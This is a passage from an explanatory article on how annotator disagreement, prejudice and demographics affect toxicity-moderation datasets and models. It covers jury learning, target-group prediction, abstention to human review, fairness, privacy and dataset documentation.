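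Jury learning was not among the 15 methods, and some of the annotators counted as dissenters may have clicked at random, which no method could predict. The errors of Gordon and colleagues' model also differed little between ethnic groups. But a group's average error can be low even when predictions for its dissenters are poor, because most of its members agree with everyone else.

### How the target-group model works

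Fleisig, Abebe and Klein used the same toxicity ratings to try to identify the relevant people automatically. Their system has two parts. The first predicts an annotator's rating from the comment and a description of the annotator, including demographics and answers about online experiences. The second generates a list of groups the comment might harm. The system matches those groups to the annotators' descriptions and predicts how the groups' members would rate the comment.

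The table compares the average errors with those of a model that sees only the text.

| What the model predicts | Text only | With annotator descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's rating | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Variance of a comment's ratings | 1.16 | 0.78 |
| Average rating in the target group | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Variance within the target group | 1.69 | 1.22 |

The last row matters because the system can flag comments that members of the target group disagree about, instead of treating the group as having one opinion.

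The system has trouble identifying which groups a comment targets. In a check of 100 comments, it named exactly the right groups for 58% and was at least partly right for 81%. The comments whose targets it missed most often attacked people for their race. When a system misses the target, it uses the wrong people's views and gives no sign of the error.

The test also covers only target-group members who rated the comment. If a group makes up 5% of the pool, five random annotators will include none of its members 77% of the time. The training set held nine-tenths of the comments, so most test annotators must also have rated comments in it. The annotators' descriptions were nearly unique, so the model may have partly identified individuals, as Orlikowski and colleagues found with other data. Giving the model an arbitrary number for each annotator didn't improve it, but Fleisig and colleagues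 suspect that their language model uses such numbers badly. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the system would predict ratings by members of a targeted group who had never labelled anything.

### When prejudice drives the labels

Some annotators may call a post harmless because they share its contempt for the people it attacks. Gordon and colleagues concede that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist model. Averaging all the annotators' labels has the same problem, except that the weight those annotators get depends on who was recruited.

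Developers can't identify prejudice by looking for unusual labels. In 2024, Fleisig and colleagues distinguished two meanings of "bias" that researchers often confuse. An annotator is statistically biased if their labels are far from the average, and socially biased if they are prejudiced against a group. Someone who recognises an insult that others miss may be far from the average, while the average itself reflects prejudice. Developers can't reliably identify prejudice from group membership either. In a study by Sap and colleagues, conservative annotators rated anti-Black posts as less toxic on average, but excluding every conservative would unfairly exclude some people because of how others labelled the posts.

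A developer has firmer grounds for discarding a label if it doesn't answer the question. The developer can repeat items to find annotators who contradict themselves, and include control items to find those who get undisputed cases wrong. Neither check requires annotators to agree on contested items. Under prescriptive instructions, the developer can also discard labels that break a written rule. If the rule counts every use of a certain slur as an attack, an annotator makes an error by labeling one harmless because the insult seems deserved.

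Descriptive instructions offer no such ground, because the developer asked for an opinion and the annotator gave one. Whether to count that opinion should depend on what the model is for. A model that forecasts how the public will react needs the labels of prejudiced people, who are part of the public. But if the model decides what a site removes, counting their labels gives people who despise a group a say in how well the site protects it, which is a good reason to give those labels no weight.

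Removing labels that a developer considers prejudiced also removes measured uncertainty. Suppose 70% of a pool calls a post offensive and the developer excludes the other 30% as prejudiced. The share calling it offensive rises to 100% and the entropy falls from 0.88 bits to zero, although nobody has changed their mind. Anyone who uses the model could mistake the effect of the developer's rule for general agreement. A developer can avoid this by training on all the labels to measure disagreement and applying the exclusion only when the system makes its decision.

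In most projects, the developer alone decides which views to exclude. Gordon and colleagues suggest letting the people affected challenge that choice, and compare this to the American court procedure for contesting the improper removal of jurors. Of the 16 moderators who designed juries, 13 aimed for diversity or equal representation, and only one mentioned giving fewer seats to groups that might harm minorities. People who agree that prejudice is a problem may still be reluctant to exclude anyone for it.

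### An explicit rule or a hidden average?

Averaging the labels of whoever signed up for a task also sets an unwritten policy about whose views count. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* argues that this makes the policy's boundaries hard to locate or contest, even when they are plainly unfair. An explicit rule, such as "half the jury seats go to people the comment is about", is easier to challenge, and critics can work out what a different rule would have done. Gordon and colleagues want organisations to publish their juries' composition and let anyone try alternatives.

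A published rule can still be unfair. A company could choose a jury composition because it produces convenient verdicts, then blame the jury for unpopular ones. Gordon and colleagues recognise this danger and insist that the company remains responsible. The word "jury" also makes the method sound more authoritative than it is. Real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another, but the method only predicts how people would rate a comment they never saw, and those people typically rated about 20 comments each.

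Explicit rules can also produce harsher decisions than people intend. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Balagopalan and others in which annotators judged things like outfits against a dress code. Annotators were less likely to call something a violation than to report the features that made it one. A system that collects the facts and applies the rule automatically would therefore find more violations than people who judge directly.

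Even so, the explicit rule makes it easier to hold people accountable. Critics can expose a badly chosen jury or an unexpectedly harsh rule, but when the same kinds of choices are hidden in an average, nobody answers for them.

### Sending contested items to people

A system can also decline to decide and pass an item to a human reviewer. *Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) makes this choice by comparing a model with a simulated crowd. The main model learns majority labels. For hate speech, small networks imitate individual annotators who had each labelled more than 2,000 texts, and the system combines their predictions into an estimated label distribution. It abstains if the main model's prediction is too far from this distribution.

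The best versions also add the main model's entropy to the distance. Otherwise, if the model and the simulated crowd both split 50/50, the distance would be zero and the system would answer despite the disagreement.

The table compares this method with abstaining whenever the main model's confidence is low. The score summarizes the system's accuracy as the number of items it answers varies from a few to all of them. A perfect score is 1.

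| Test set | Low confidence | Crowd-Calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, same sources as training | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Hate speech, Davidson | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Hate speech, Founta | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| ChaosNLI | 0.81 | 0.86 |

On ChaosNLI, a system that had to be right 90% of the time could answer 8% of the pairs using its own confidence, or 36% using the simulated crowd. The gains on the three unfamiliar hate speech datasets are less certain, because Khurana and colleagues report results from whichever set of annotators worked best on each. The choice of annotators also affects whose disagreement can stop an automatic decision.

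In these tests, a correct answer still means one that matches the dataset's single label. The method can detect when a model departs from the crowd, but it may not protect a minority within that crowd. For the comment that everyone in a 5% group and a tenth of the others find offensive, the model and the simulated crowd would probably both lean heavily towards "not offensive", so the system would answer.

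Measuring disagreement among AI agents is another option. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, prompted GPT-5.4-Nano to judge posts from five perspectives, such as preventing harm and protecting free expression. They looked for posts on which the agents gave similar reasons but reached different decisions. A signal based on the agents' reasons and decisions correlated at 0.41 with annotators' disagreement, compared with 0.34 for the split in decisions alone. Wawer and Chudziak warn that this doesn't prove a conflict of values. All five agents were also the same model, so they could share its blind spots.

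### The most disputed item isn't always the riskiest

Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, found that predicting where people disagree and predicting which decisions would be harmful require different signals. The study tested a cheap commercial moderation model on 142,658 comments. The model's own uncertainty ranked a highly disputed comment above a less disputed one only 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Using the uncertainty of the answers to six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was a threat or an insult, raised this to 75%. But the model's own uncertainty better predicted which decisions would be harmful.

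The problem affects some models more than others. On a smaller sample of 435 comments, the same model's own uncertainty reached 56%, while specialist moderation models reached up to 77%.

A calculation shows why the two signals can differ. Suppose leaving up a toxic comment carries a loss of 4, removing a harmless one a loss of 1, and human review a loss of 0.5. Yadav treats p, the share of annotators who call a comment toxic, as the probability that it is toxic. The expected loss is then 4p for leaving the comment up and 1 − p for removing it.

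| Share who call it toxic | Leave up | Remove | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.145 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Disagreement is greatest at 0.50, but review has no advantage there because removal has the same expected loss. The advantage of review is largest at 0.20. Review also has the lowest expected loss for the comment at 0.145, so giving missed harm a high weight can protect a small group even when it is outvoted. Choosing that weight is again a decision about whose interests count.

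### Who bears the delays and the errors?

The calculation adds up harms that fall on different people. While a comment waits for review, the delay harms the people it attacks if the comment stays up, or its author if the site hides it. Members of a targeted community can be harmed both ways, since a system may leave attacks on them online while holding back their own posts for using reclaimed slurs.

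*When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) argues that sending an item to a reviewer is not a neutral choice. Its method compares a plain English version of a message with one that mixes languages, and sends the message to review if the system would treat them differently. This catches unstable decisions, but if a site used it only on mixed-language posts, the people who write them would wait for review more often than those who write in English.

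In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether moderation models are less certain about some annotators' labels than others. For each annotator's label, they compared the model's error against that label with its error against the majority label. For 11 models on two datasets, they then measured how far each annotator group's pattern differed from the overall pattern. They conclude that the models are most uncertain about labels from non-white annotators.

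The results don't clearly support this. On the first dataset, the differences were mostly larger for non-white annotators, but on the second, non-white men had the smallest difference for 10 of the 11 models. No difference exceeded about 0.01. The measure also shows how much a group's pattern differs but not in which direction, and small groups tend to differ more by chance. The risk Urbinati and colleagues identified is worth checking, but their results don't establish which group a real review system would disadvantage.

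*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes a classifier that abstains when a decision looks discriminatory as well as when it is uncertain. It treated demographic groups more equally, on the cases it decided, than one that abstained only when uncertain. Reviewers handle the remaining cases, so the fairness of the whole system depends on what they do.

A reviewer is in effect one more annotator. If a site drew its reviewers from the pool in the opening example, a randomly chosen reviewer would have only a 14.5% chance of finding the disputed comment offensive. The group targeted by the comment would wait for a decision that would usually go against them. Sending comments about a group to reviewers who belong to it would change those odds, but those reviewers would also have to read more abuse.

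### Privacy, tokenism and the burden on minority annotators

Giving particular groups more weight requires knowing who belongs to them. In the ratings that both the jury model and the target-group model used, more than 91% of the distinct sets of personal answers matched only one annotator. Someone who knew a colleague's age, race, religion and politics might therefore be able to find out how that person rated hundreds of words of abuse. In a country that persecutes a group, its members may be unable to identify themselves safely.

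Developers can reduce the risk by asking annotators for less information. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein found that race, social media use and annotators' opinions on whether toxic posts are a problem predicted ratings about as well as the full set of demographics. The study by Lowmanstone and colleagues also suggests that predictions aren't noticeably worse for annotators who supply fewer labels, although it didn't test what happens when people withhold labels.

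Gordon and colleagues propose differential privacy, which adds noise so that no one person's data can change the results much. This conflicts with the purpose of a jury, because if a dataset has only a few people from a small group, the noise that hides each of them will also obscure the views the jury was supposed to include.

Simulated jurors also make tokenism easy. A company could hire a few people from a minority, model them and present every later verdict as including that minority's views. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein warn against using their model's predictions to replace recruiting a diverse pool of annotators. They suggest using the model to find the items that most need a community's own judgement, then asking its members.

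Muhumuza and colleagues recommend annotators from targeted communities, but point out that the work exposes these annotators to repeated slurs and threats against people like themselves. They call for fair pay, voluntary participation, clear warnings and mental-health support. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues add that the burden is hard to justify if the community doesn't get a better service in return.

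### What should dataset documentation disclose?

Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues recommend documenting how annotators were chosen and what the developer did with their labels, as well as the instructions and demographics that earlier guidelines request. The table shows what other people could check with these disclosures.

| Disclosure | What it lets others check |
|---|---|
| The target population and the reason for choosing it | Whether the labels suit a new use |
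| Recruitment method, restrictions and number of annotators | Which groups the pool may have missed |
| Number of items each annotator labelled | Whether a few people dominate the data |
| Demographics relevant to the task | Whether weighting is possible |
| Full instructions and context | Which question the annotators answered |
| Filters, discarded labels and the reasons for them | Whether apparent agreement comes from exclusion |
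| Individual labels, where safe | What a different rule would have decided |

The last item conflicts with privacy, since individual labels are most useful when they come with personal details about the annotators. A developer can publish label counts for broad groups and give researchers access to the individual records under a confidentiality agreement. Even counts can identify people in very small groups, so the developer may have to merge those groups with others and state which ones it merged.
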